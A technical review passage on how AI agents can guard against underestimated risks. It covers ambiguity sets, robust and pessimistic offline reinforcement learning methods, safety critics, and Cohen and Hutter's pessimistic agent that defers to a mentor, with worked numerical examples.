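A KL set handles severe underestimates quite well. When the estimated probability of a disaster falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, the set needs about three times the radius, while an agent that uses CVaR would need an α a hundred times smaller. But no KL set, however large, includes an outcome that the model rules out. Ganguly notes in *Geometry-Aware, Adaptive Risk for Agents* that KL divergence is infinite if any probability moves to such an outcome, and that it ignores how far the probability moves. A Wasserstein set can include a disaster with an estimated probability of zero, with hardly any extra radius. Sets that limit the plain difference between two probabilities can include it too.

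A Wasserstein set can still lead to the wrong choice if its radius is the same for every action. Suppose the model gives both actions a zero chance of disaster and the radius is 0.02. The adversary can move 2% of either action's probability to disaster. The novel action's lowest value is −0.04 and the routine action's is −1.02, so the agent still picks the novel one. If a long record of routine work justifies a radius of 0.002 for the routine action, its lowest value rises to 0.80 and the agent correctly picks it. The agent therefore needs to know which of its estimates are less reliable, as it did when shrinking them toward a prior. It also needs the disaster on its list of outcomes, so a Wasserstein set doesn't help the robot that has no concept of a forklift.

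Ganguly proposes adjusting the set as the agent works, tightening it as evidence accumulates and relaxing it when the agent detects that conditions have changed. This would help an agent that notices wet weather in time. But an agent that has worked only in dry weather would have a very tight set on the first wet day, and it might not detect the change until after a disaster.

### Ambiguity and misspecification

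Economists arrived at maximin in a different way. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, while 30% to 70% of the balls in a second urn are red and the rest are black. Correctly guessing the color of the next ball drawn pays 100. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color they have to name. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this preference, because if red is less likely than 50%, black is more likely.

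In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which such preferences are consistent. A person whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as though they hold a set of probability distributions and choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility, a rule called maxmin expected utility. A bet on either color in the second urn has a minimum expected utility of 30, compared with 50 for the first urn. The person values hedging because tossing a coin to decide which color to name makes a bet on the second urn also worth 50, whatever the urn contains.

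Here the set describes a person's preferences, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it contains the true probability. An agent whose set goes no higher than *p* = 0.1% can satisfy every axiom and still take the novel action. The axioms make its choices consistent, but only evidence about the world can show that its set is wide enough.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought ideas from engineering control theory into economics, replaced the fixed set with a penalty. The agent has one reference model *P*, and the adversary may choose any distribution *Q* but pays for departing from *P*. The agent values an action at

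min over *Q* of { E_Q[value] + θ × KL(*Q*, *P*) },

where a high θ means that the agent trusts its reference model. If the reference model puts *p* at 0.1%, the novel action is worth 1.67 with θ = 50, and the agent takes it. With θ = 20 it is worth −1.02, and the agent refuses. This formula is the entropic risk measure from the previous section written for gains, with *k* = 1/θ, so an agent can have exactly the same preferences because it dislikes chance or because it distrusts its model. Osogami proved the equivalent result for MDPs.

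The penalty has no sharp boundary, so the adversary can still choose a model slightly further from the reference for a slightly larger penalty. But because the penalty is a KL divergence, the novel action still has a value of 2 for every θ if the modeled *p* is zero.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, first circulated in 2020 by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, combines the set and the penalty. It distinguishes ambiguity, which is not knowing which of several models is right, from misspecification, which is the possibility that all of them are wrong. The agent takes a set of models seriously, and the adversary incurs a penalty only for departing from the nearest one. As the penalty grows without limit, the rule becomes ordinary maximin over the set.

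The agent in the earlier example considers only *p* = 0.1% and *p* = 0.5%, but the true value is 2%. A maximin planner values the novel action at 1.49 and takes it. If the agent also allows for misspecification with a penalty weight of 50, it values the action at 0.35 and refuses, which is the right choice even though neither of its models is correct. With a weight of 100, however, it values the action at 1.12 and accepts. The agent can't learn the right weight from its two models, because the weight expresses how wrong both of them could be. The developers still have to make that judgment, but this approach makes it explicit.

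### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory intended to let an agent learn without realizability, the assumption that the true model is among its hypotheses. That assumption is strong partly because an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions that describes part of the world and leaves the rest open.

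For example, the weather might follow a pattern too complicated for any model the agent can compute. An ordinary hypothesis about disasters that depend on the weather must still predict the weather, and it will be wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could specify only that the chance of disaster on each attempt is between 0 and 5%. It is correct if the true chance stays in that range, however it varies.

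The agent spreads its belief over several such hypotheses and evaluates a policy by its worst case within each. When it updates on an observation, it also keeps track of how well its policy would have done if it had observed something else. If it only updated each distribution and took the new minimum, its preferences could reverse, and it might want to abandon a plan that was best at the start.

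The theory's main guarantee is a regret bound. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment, while infra-Bayesian regret compares it with the best value that any policy could guarantee under a correct hypothesis. For suitable classes of hypotheses, infra-Bayesian regret per decision becomes negligible over a long enough run.

Suppose the agent has one hypothesis that the novel action's *p* is always at most 0.1% and another that it is always at most 5%. If *p* is actually 0.05%, both hypotheses are correct, and the agent should eventually average at least 1.898 per decision. If *p* is actually 2%, only the wider hypothesis is correct, and the bound guarantees an average of 1, which the agent can get from the routine action. So, unlike an ordinary robust planner, which has to commit to one set of possible models in advance, the agent can benefit from a narrow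 hypothesis that turns out to be true without relying on it permanently.

This improves on realizability, but some hypothesis still has to be true. A regret bound also describes long-run performance. To find out that the narrow hypothesis is false, the agent may have to take the novel action many times and suffer some of its disasters. If a disaster destroys the agent, it cannot recover, so such bounds hold only for classes that exclude these traps or make them avoidable.

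Kosoy later proved regret bounds for a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In her version, an adversary picks each outcome from a set that depends on the chosen option. These settings are much simpler than those a warehouse robot or a program on the internet would face. A practical agent would need to generate useful partial hypotheses, keep track of many of them and find the worst case within each. The hardness results for robust MDPs suggest that finding the worst case can be intractable on its own.

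### When caution costs too much

A planner can't make itself safe just by putting every conceivable model in its set. If both actions could lead to disaster every time, each has a lowest value of −100, and maximin gives no reason to prefer the routine. Smaller sets can also produce useless policies. Chris Gaskett objected in 2003 that extreme pessimism performs badly in reinforcement learning. He was concerned with agents that don't fully control their own future actions, and proposed a compromise in which the agent values the next state at

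(1 − β) × (value of its best action) + β × (value of its worst action).

With β = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning, and with β = 1 the agent assumes it will always act as badly as possible. The results depend heavily on β. If the best action in a state is worth 1 and the worst −100, the state is worth −0.01 with β = 0.01 and −9.1 with β = 0.1.

Rigter similarly objects that robust planning may give up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in one very unlikely case. One response is to plan against a finite sample of plausible models. Each sampled model covers the whole environment, so it preserves the links between states that a rectangular set ignores. The drone would then face a headwind on only one leg. However, planning against such a sample is much harder to compute, and if the developers sample from a biased belief, the sample will probably miss the true model.

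Minimax regret keeps the same set of models but changes the objective. For each model, the planner calculates how much a policy loses compared with the best policy for that model, and it picks the policy whose largest loss is smallest. Suppose *p* could be anything from 0 to 1.5%. The novel action's lowest value is 0.47, so a maximin planner chooses the routine action. But the routine action could lose as much as 1 compared with the novel action, if *p* is 0, while the novel action could lose at most 0.53 compared with the routine one. A planner that minimizes the largest regret therefore chooses the novel action. If *p* could be as high as 5%, the novel action could lose 4.1, and both planners choose the routine action.

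The choice between these rules can matter a good deal when an agent's model tends to underestimate danger. If the highest *p* in the set is between 0.98% and 1.96%, an agent using maximin refuses the novel action, while one using minimax regret accepts it. If the true *p* is 2%, just outside the set, refusing is the right choice. Maximin's extra caution leaves a margin for error in the set, which minimax regret lacks because it also guards against missing a good opportunity.

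Robustness can also make outcomes worse when other agents are involved. Ganguly describes agents that learn together and could all benefit from cooperating. The returns from cooperation vary more than those from defection because they depend on what the partner does. An agent that guards against low returns therefore cooperates less readily, which makes cooperation less stable. Ganguly suggests controlling the variability that the partner's learning adds to the agent's learning updates, rather than the variability of the returns.

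How much an agent loses by refusing an action also depends on what it can do instead. An agent that can hand a difficult decision to a mentor loses less by being pessimistic than one that can only fall back on its routine.

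## How do agents that learn from recorded data build in pessimism?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions, such as hospital files or driving logs, because trying new actions would be costly or dangerous. The agent can't test whether an action is as good as its model predicts, so most methods make it pessimistic about actions that the records cover poorly. This pessimism helps if the model is wrong for lack of data, but not if the records themselves are misleading.

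### Model exploitation

Developers often fit a model of the environment to the records and then search for the policy that does best in that model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues warn in *MOPO* (2020) that the model becomes less accurate further from the recorded behavior, and that the search may end up in regions where the model is wrong. This problem, called model exploitation, is the optimizer's curse in a learned simulator. The errors also build up, because a mistake that moves a simulated robot slightly outside the recorded states is likely to make the model's next prediction worse. Many methods therefore simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states.

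An agent that learns by acting can correct such mistakes because it tries the overrated action and sees the result. It can even benefit from optimism. *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic* (Nauman and Cygan, 2025) trains an optimistic policy to gather experience and a pessimistic one to learn from it. An offline agent can't gather new experience, so nothing corrects its optimism about an action before deployment.

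### The lower confidence bound

Under the simplest pessimistic rule, the agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each action's estimated value and picks the action with the highest result. If the penalty is large enough, each penalized value is a lower confidence bound on the action's true value.

Suppose an agent has 10,000 records of a routine action worth 1 and four records of each of ten novel actions, each worth 0.5. Individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error (the typical error of an average) is 0.01 for the routine action and 0.5 for each novel one. The highest of the ten novel estimates averages 1.27, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will usually choose a novel one. If the agent first subtracts three standard errors from each estimate, the highest novel score averages −0.23 and the routine score averages 0.97.

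Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a short proof of how much this rule can lose. Let *k* be the chosen action and *m* the best one. Write *V* for an estimate, *t* for a true value and *b* for a penalty, and suppose that every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. Then

*t*ₘ − *t*ₖ ≤ *t*ₘ − (*V*ₖ − *b*ₖ) ≤ *t*ₘ − (*V*ₘ − *b*ₘ) ≤ 2*b*ₘ.

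The first step holds because the chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because its lower bound is the highest. The third holds because *V*ₘ is at most *b*ₘ below the truth. In the example, the agent loses at most 0.06, twice the penalty on the routine action. The large penalties on the novel actions don't affect this bound, but it would be 3 if a novel action were the best.

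Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this to sequences of decisions. Their agent starts at the last step and works backward. At each step, it estimates the reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts a penalty, and picks the action with the highest result. If the penalties cover the errors in every state and for every action, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most

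2 × (the total penalty that the best policy would incur, on average).

The records therefore need to cover a good policy, but not all the bad ones. This helps in practice because people who record dangerous work have usually tried to do it safely. When the transitions and rewards depend linearly on known features and the records cover the best policy well, the loss shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of recorded runs, so quadrupling the runs halves it.

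### Is pessimism the best rule?

Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the linear case, no method can have a much better worst-case loss than theirs. Xiao and colleagues show that this is weaker praise than it sounds. They study single decisions in which the agent picks the action with the highest value of

(average recorded payoff) + *c*/√(number of records).

A negative *c* makes the agent pessimistic, a positive *c* makes it optimistic, and a *c* of zero makes it use the averages as they are. For *c* in a certain range, pessimistic, optimistic and neutral rules all have a worst-case loss within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible. But for any rule, there is an environment where it loses arbitrarily many times more than some other reasonable rule would.

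Whether pessimism or optimism does better depends on what the records contain. If they cover at least one good action well and no bad ones, a pessimist will pick a good action, while an optimist may pick a bad one that nobody tried. If they cover only the bad actions, which is rarer, the optimist does better. When the records cover a random five of ten actions, the pessimist has the better guarantee with a probability of at least 99.6%. Xiao and colleagues also found in simulations that pessimism was the best of the three rules more often as the number of actions rose.

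Another way to justify pessimism is to judge each loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value. By that standard, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, and the other two can be arbitrarily worse.

These results don't account for catastrophes. Every action in the main analysis has an average payoff between 0 and 1, so an agent can lose as much by missing a good action as by choosing a bad one. An agent that could lose 100 by acting and gain only 2 has a stronger reason for pessimism than these theorems provide.

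### Penalties, lowered values and adversarial models

MOPO, the method from Yu and colleagues, applies the penalty to the reward. It has four steps:

1. Train an ensemble of models on the records. Each model predicts a distribution over next states.
2. For each simulated action, compute *u*, an estimate of the model's error.
3. Replace the reward *r* with *r* − λ*u*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
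4. Train a policy on short simulated runs with these reduced rewards.

Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's penalized return in the model is never higher than its true return if *u* is at least as large as the model's error everywhere. Even with a perfect *u*, this guarantee can require severe penalties. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the agent discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so total returns lie between −100 and 100. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability in a single step, its estimate of the later return could be wrong by 2. The penalty for that step must then be about 2, twice the largest reward.

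In practice, nobody knows the true error, so developers use rules of thumb based on the ensemble instead, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes. MOPO uses the models' own predicted spread. That spread can be large for a well-understood action with random results, and small when each model is confident but their predictions conflict. Other versions measure how much the models disagree. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that such penalties detected model errors well but were less good at detecting how far an action was from the recorded data. Detecting model errors matters more here, because a model can be accurate about some unfamiliar actions, and penalizing those would only waste opportunities.

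MOPO dates from 2020, but its basic approach is still common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, presents uncertainty penalties as a standard remedy. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) uses the largest standard deviation in the ensemble as its penalty. It also notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance when the records include expert behavior.

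Another approach lowers the value estimates directly, so it doesn't need an estimate of the model's error. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a term to the training objective that pushes down the values of actions the policy favors and pushes up those of recorded actions. In a simple table of values, the estimate for an action falls by

α × (policy's probability of the action / its share of the records − 1),

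where α sets the strength. If the policy picks an action half the time but it makes up only 1% of the records, its estimate falls by 49α. The reduction depends on the action's share of the records rather than their number, so with a fixed α it is the same for a hundred records as for a million. COMBO, a later method, applies the same idea to simulated data.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, instead change the model's transitions. Their method alternates between two kinds of update. One improves the policy in the current model, and the other changes the model to make that policy do worse. The changed model must still fit the records. In symbols, the average over the records of

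(distance between the changed prediction and the original one)²

may not exceed a limit ξ. Outside the records the model can change freely, so the policy learns to expect bad results there.

This is robust planning with a set of models defined by the records, so its guarantee holds if the true model is in that set. The averaging allows a wider range of probabilities for rarely recorded actions. Suppose 99% of the records are of the routine action, 1% are of the novel one, and ξ = 0.0001. The adversary can move up to 10% of the novel action's probability to disaster, but only about 1% of the routine action's. In the two-action example, the novel action's estimated *p* of 0.1% could rise to 10.1%, so its lowest value is −8.3. The routine action's lowest value is about −0.01, so the agent correctly chooses the routine action.

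*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts the RAMBO researchers' argument against COMBO. They claim that lowering value estimates, as COMBO does, creates local peaks where a policy can get stuck during training. They say this is less likely with RAMBO because its adversary changes as the policy does.

### One penalty for chance and ignorance

These methods are cautious about the model but maximize the average return. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, propose a method called 1R2R that uses risk aversion against both chance and ignorance. It trains an ensemble of neural networks on the records and treats them as equally likely descriptions of the environment. It then generates simulated runs as follows:

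1. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy pick an action.
2. Draw several possible next states from the ensemble.
3. Raise the probabilities of the next states with low estimated value, according to a risk measure such as CVaR, the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases.
4. Draw the actual next state from these altered probabilities and add the step to the simulated data.

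Each simulated run lasts only a few steps before a new one begins, and the method trains the policy on a mixture of simulated and real data. With ten possible next states and α = 0.1, the simulation always moves to the worst of the ten. That state is likely to be bad if the networks disagree about an action, or if they agree that its results are highly random, because in both cases the predictions are spread out.

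Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision. The agent picks a number *a* and receives a reward that depends on it. With ordinary training, the agent picks *a* = 1, which lies outside the data, because the model wrongly predicts a high reward there. Among the actions in the data, *a* = 0.4 has the highest average reward, but its rewards vary a lot. With CVaR at α = 0.1, the agent picks *a* = −0.35, where the rewards vary less.

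The agent has avoided *a* = 1 because of its ignorance, and *a* = 0.4 because of chance. If its developers cared only about errors in the model, they would have wanted 0.4. 1R2R can't make this distinction. If the predictions are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ_A from chance and σ_E from disagreement, CVaR at α = 0.1 is roughly

(average value) − 1.755 × √(σ_A² + σ_E²),

when the value rises by 1 per unit of the next state. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves the result unchanged. Rigter and colleagues suggest separate settings for each kind of uncertainty as future work, which they think might matter if the estimates of either are poor.

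The tests of 1R2R used recorded data from simulated robots, currency trading and HIV treatment. In the trading task, the agent has to convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline, while the exchange rate varies. In the HIV task, it chooses doses of two drugs whose effects vary randomly. The table gives scores on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. CODAC is an earlier risk-averse method that lowers value estimates for unfamiliar actions.

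| Method | Currency, worst 10% of runs | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% of runs | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the score in the worst runs but lowered the average score by about a fifth. Most of that gain came from caution about chance, since 1R2R did nearly as well with a single model, which leaves no disagreement between models to signal what the agent doesn't know. The robot tests without added randomness are better evidence about caution toward that kind of uncertainty. In those tests, removing either the risk aversion or the ensemble made training unstable on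 some data sets.

1R2R did less well on records that mixed mediocre and expert behavior. On a simulated walking robot pushed by random forces, 1R2R scored 10.8 in the worst tenth of runs, while TD3+BC, a simple method that stays close to the recorded actions, scored 60.2. Each model in the ensemble predicts a normal distribution, which can't represent the outcomes of an action that nearly always succeeds but occasionally ends in disaster. Rigter and colleagues also chose the length of the simulated runs and the degree of risk aversion by testing policies in the real task environment. An agent with only records couldn't do this, so the scores probably overstate how well it would do.

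### When the risk estimate itself is wrong

Risk measures magnify a model's errors. If a model of the novel action puts *p* at 0.1% instead of 0.5%, it overestimates the expected value by 0.41 but the CVaR at α = 0.05 by 8.16. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes minimizing estimated risk unreliable. They instead minimize the highest risk across a set of plausible alternative models.

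MR-IQN trains several critics, which are learned functions that each estimate the whole distribution of returns from an action. It takes the lowest mean and the highest standard deviation among the critics, then forms the set of all distributions that have this mean and standard deviation and lie within some distance of the most pessimistic critic's estimate. This distance grows as the critics disagree more. The policy then minimizes the worst risk in this set, with a penalty for departing from recorded actions.

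If the allowed distance is large, the worst CVaR for a given mean and standard deviation is

mean − √((1 − α)/α) × standard deviation.

At α = 0.05, this is 4.36 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.06 for a normal distribution. The method therefore allows for a much worse tail than the critics predict.

In a currency-trading test, MR-IQN scored 557 on average in the worst half of outcomes, against 454 for a similar method that used the estimated risk. However, MR-IQN's results varied by 173 between training runs, more than the difference between the methods. The gap was clearer with another risk measure, at 1,640 to 1,308. In simulated drone flights, MR-IQN collided in 11.6% of runs and the similar method in 14.8%.

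Yoo and Woo compared MR-IQN with 1R2R only on the standard robot tests, where the two methods' average scores were nearly equal (68.6 and 67.8). MR-IQN did better when the researchers left out the records of random behavior. But those tests have little of the randomness that both methods are meant to handle, so it remains unclear which is better for an agent that faces rare disasters.

The set of alternatives also depends entirely on the critics. Suppose all the agent's records of the novel action show a payoff of 2, and every critic learns this exactly. They agree on a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0, so the only plausible alternative is a guaranteed payoff of 2.

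### Safety critics

Some agents estimate danger separately from reward. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how much future harm an action will cause or how likely it is to lead to failure. The agent maximizes reward while keeping this estimate below a limit.

Many reinforcement learning methods train two reward critics and use the lower estimate, which guards against overestimating reward. Nauman and Cygan explain that this equals the average of the two estimates minus half the gap between them, and that it makes the agent behave approximately as if it were risk-averse. The same rule would be optimistic for safety critics, which estimate the chance of disaster, because the dangerous error there is underestimation. A pessimistic agent has to use the higher estimate instead. If two safety critics estimate a 0.5% and a 2.5% chance of disaster, the lower estimate is within the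 0.98% limit from the two-action example, but the higher one is far above it.

The difference is large when the agent searches many actions. Take the earlier example of a hundred novel actions with a true risk of 2%, where each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The chance that at least one action appears to be within the limit is:

- 98% with the lower of two estimates
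- 88% with a single critic
- 4% with the higher of two estimates

If the two critics share an error, taking the higher estimate won't correct it.

Underestimates of cost can also spread during training, as overestimates of reward do in Q-learning, because a safety critic learns the cost of an action partly from its own estimate of what follows. Many methods enforce a limit on cost with a penalty weight that rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. If the critic underestimates the cost, the weight can fall to zero while the policy is breaking the limit. An offline agent has only the estimates, so it can't detect this from the real costs of its actions, as an agent acting in the world could.

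In 2020, Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed conservative safety critics, which reverse the adjustment made in conservative Q-learning. Training raises the estimated probability of failure for actions that the policy favors and lowers it for recorded ones. They designed the method for agents that explore, but the reversed adjustment also suits recorded data. Their agent draws actions from its policy until the critic accepts one. This tends to select actions whose risk the critic underestimates, so the critic must overestimate risk by enough to compensate.

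Yoo and Woo mention other work that limits the CVaR of the cost instead of its average. This gives more weight to rare accidents, except those the safety critic estimates to have zero probability.

### Missing variables and corrupted records

The proof that the lower confidence bound works assumes that each estimate differs from the truth by no more than its penalty. To guarantee this, Jin and colleagues assume that the records come from the environment in which the agent will act. This requires the recorded state and action to capture everything earlier in the records that affects the outcome. Biased records can violate this assumption in ways the agent can't detect.

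In the earlier weather example, the novel action led to disaster one time in ten in wet weather and its true *p* was 2%, but the records came from a drier place. The same error can arise when the records come from the agent's own workplace. Suppose the human operators there checked the weather first, and only 1% of their novel actions took place on wet days. If nobody recorded the weather, the operators' caution makes the novel action's *p* appear to be 0.1% instead of 2%.

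Hoeffding's 95% lower bound, a standard one that assumes only that payoffs lie between −100 and 2, subtracts 102 × √(1.5/*n*) from the average payoff in *n* records. With 10,000 records, the novel action scores 0.65, so the agent chooses the routine. More records shrink the penalty but don't reduce the bias, so with 50,000 the novel action scores 1.34 and the agent takes it, although it is really worth −0.04.

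Corrupted records can have the same effect. If a disaster destroys the robot's log nineteen times out of twenty, a true *p* of 2% will also appear as about 0.1%. This can happen even if the surviving records are accurate and there are a great many of them.

Pessimism can even make such a bias more harmful, because it favors the actions with the most records. Suppose a routine action has a long log that is missing most of its accidents, and a safer alternative has a short but accurate log. The pessimistic agent subtracts little from the routine action's estimated value and a lot from the alternative's, so it may choose the more dangerous action even when the alternative has the better recorded average. To correct the error, the developers would need to know how the accidents went missing or have evidence from outside the log.

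## Can an agent avoid dangers that nobody specified?

In a complex environment, designers can't list every disaster an agent should avoid. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that doesn't need such a list. It is pessimistic about anything that has never happened before, and it can hand a decision to a trusted mentor, which can be a person or a policy. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given disaster. However, the proof assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the models the agent considers, and the agent would need unlimited computing power.

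### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a list of world-models, possibly infinite, and gives each a probability above zero. A world-model predicts observations and rewards from the whole history, so it can describe an environment that changes over time or never repeats a state. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Update the probability of every world-model with Bayes' rule.
2. Rank the models by probability and keep the top ones until their total exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of pessimism.
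3. Find the policy whose lowest expected return among these models is highest. Call that return *Y*.
4. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model (a hypothesis about how the mentor behaves) at random, according to their probabilities. Calculate *X*, the return the mentor would get if both were true.
5. Draw a random positive number *Z*. If *X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* = 0, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 3.

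Step 3 applies the maximin rule from robust planning to a set defined by the agent's own beliefs. Returns range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take its usual route or a shortcut, and it has three world-models.

| World-model | Probability | Value of usual route | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: nothing blocks the shortcut | 90% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Slow: people sometimes block it | 7% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
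| Forklift: forklifts use it | 3% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With β = 0.95, the robot keeps only the clear and slow models, which together have a probability of 97%. The shortcut's lowest value under these models is 0.8, so the robot prefers the shortcut. With β = 0.98, the robot also keeps the forklift model, which reduces the shortcut's lowest value to 0.1, so the robot prefers the usual route.

Suppose the robot is sure that the mentor would take the shortcut, and *Z* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. With β = 0.98, *Y* is 0.5. If the robot draws the clear model, *X* is 0.9, so it asks the mentor when *Z* is below 0.4, which happens 20% of the time. Over all three models, it asks about 19% of the time. With β = 0.95, *Y* is 0.8 and it asks only 4.5% of the time.

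The robot can start using the shortcut after seeing the mentor use it without incident. If the forklift model predicts a forklift on half of all trips, one uneventful trip cuts that model's probability from 3% to 1.5%. A robot with β = 0.98 then drops the model and starts using the shortcut. With β = 0.999, it would need five uneventful trips. If the forklift model is correct, the chance of the robot being misled in this way is 50% with one trip and about 3% with five.

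### What Cohen and Hutter prove

In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. The proof depends on the agent's most probable models eventually predicting the consequences of the behavior it observes correctly. If the mentor's policy kept being better than the agent's, the agent would keep asking the mentor, whose actions would provide enough data for all the agent's top models to estimate the value of the mentor's policy accurately. But the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so it would have switched to the mentor's policy or a better one.

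The probability of asking also falls to zero, since the agent asks only when it thinks the mentor might do better. The agent may still never stop asking. If the probability at step *t* were 1/*t*, for example, it would fall to zero while the expected number of questions grew without limit.

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, though heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

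The safety theorem is about events, meaning conditions that a program could check from the history and the agent's next action, such as "the robot enters the loading bay". For an event *E* within a chosen limit on computational complexity, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the true model's initial probability and *c* depends on the event.

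To prove this, Cohen and Hutter imagine a trap model that matches the real world until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, the true model and the trap model make the same predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, *c*. The true model's probability is unlikely to fall far, because the chance that it ever drops to 1/*k* of its initial value is at most 1/*k*. If β is high enough, the agent will therefore probably keep the trap model in its set. When it does, any plan that immediately causes *E* has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent picks another plan. If every plan has a value of zero, it asks the mentor.

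The required β can be very high. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 1% and the trap model with a tenth of that. A 95% guarantee then requires β = 99.995%. If the mentor first acts long enough to raise the true model's probability to 50%, β = 99.75% is enough.

In an AI Alignment Forum post about the agent, Cohen points out that the designers don't need to define the disaster, only to set an upper bound on its complexity (michaelcohen, 2020). One of his examples is the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead." More complex events require a higher β. The theorem covers actions that cause *E* immediately. Taking an action that will probably lead to *E* later is also an event, but it may be more complex than *E* and so require a higher β.

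### What the proofs assume

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's list of world-models includes the true one and that its list of mentor-models includes the mentor's policy. They argue that the assumption about the world is harmless if the list contains every computable model, but no real agent could use such a list.

They also assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number, so *Y* = 0 causes the agent to ask only finitely many times. According to michaelcohen, breaking this assumption would invalidate only the performance results, not the safety theorem.

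The safety theorem still holds if the mentor is careless, but it is less useful. Once the mentor has caused a disaster, that disaster is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem doesn't rule out the agent repeating it. Cohen and Hutter rely on the mentor to act safely rather than to supervise the agent. They note that a person might not recognize a dangerous sequence of actions in time to stop it, even if she would never carry it out herself.

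Finally, the agent is impossible to run unless its list of models is very simple. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. He warns that such approximations might not preserve the safety results. RAMBO, described in the previous section, trains its model against the policy in a similar way.

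### When all the likely models share a bias

In the two-action example, suppose the agent gives 99.9% probability to *p* = 0.1% and 0.1% to the true value of 2%. With β = 0.99, it leaves the true model out, values the novel action at 1.898 and may take it. The theorem guarantees nothing here, because with *c* = 0.1 the bound is 1 − 100 = −99, and every probability is above that. If the agent gave the true model zero probability, no β would give a guarantee.

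The agent may still be cautious about taking the novel action for the first time. If its list includes a trap model for every likely model, one of them will match the biased model until someone takes the novel action, then predict zero reward forever. A pessimistic enough agent would keep that trap model in its set and avoid the action, however low its estimate of *p*. But if the mentor takes the action a few times without a disaster, those results refute the trap model, and the agent relies on its biased estimate again. The trap models protect the agent better against new kinds of action than against familiar ones that its models misjudge.

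A richer list of models can help when the agent moves to a different place. Suppose all its records come from the dry site. A model in which *p* is 0.1% there and 2% elsewhere fits those records exactly as well as one in which *p* is 0.1% everywhere, so more records from the dry site can't change the ratio of their probabilities. If every model instead had a single *p* for all places, a thousand records with one disaster would make *p* = 2% about ten million times less likely relative to *p* = 0.1%, even at the new site.

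### Would the agent be useful?

In a comment on michaelcohen's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that a method that uses no knowledge of human values can be both safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and useful enough to replace other AI techniques. The objection is strong because the trap argument applies equally to harmless events, so an agent pessimistic enough never to start a new kind of disaster may also never be the first to try a new medicine.

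Shah adds that with a safe β, the agent might always defer to the mentor. Taken literally, this conflicts with the theorem that the probability of asking falls to zero. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, so the agent could depend on its mentor for a very long time. Cohen concedes much of this in the post, writing that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and that he doesn't know how useful it would be at a level of pessimism we could be confident is safe.

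Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic. They ask how often people miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real given the evidence those people have, and hesitantly answer "very often". An agent with β = 0.99 could therefore outperform a human mentor by exploiting those patterns. This is plausible, but the safety theorem may require a β well above 0.99.

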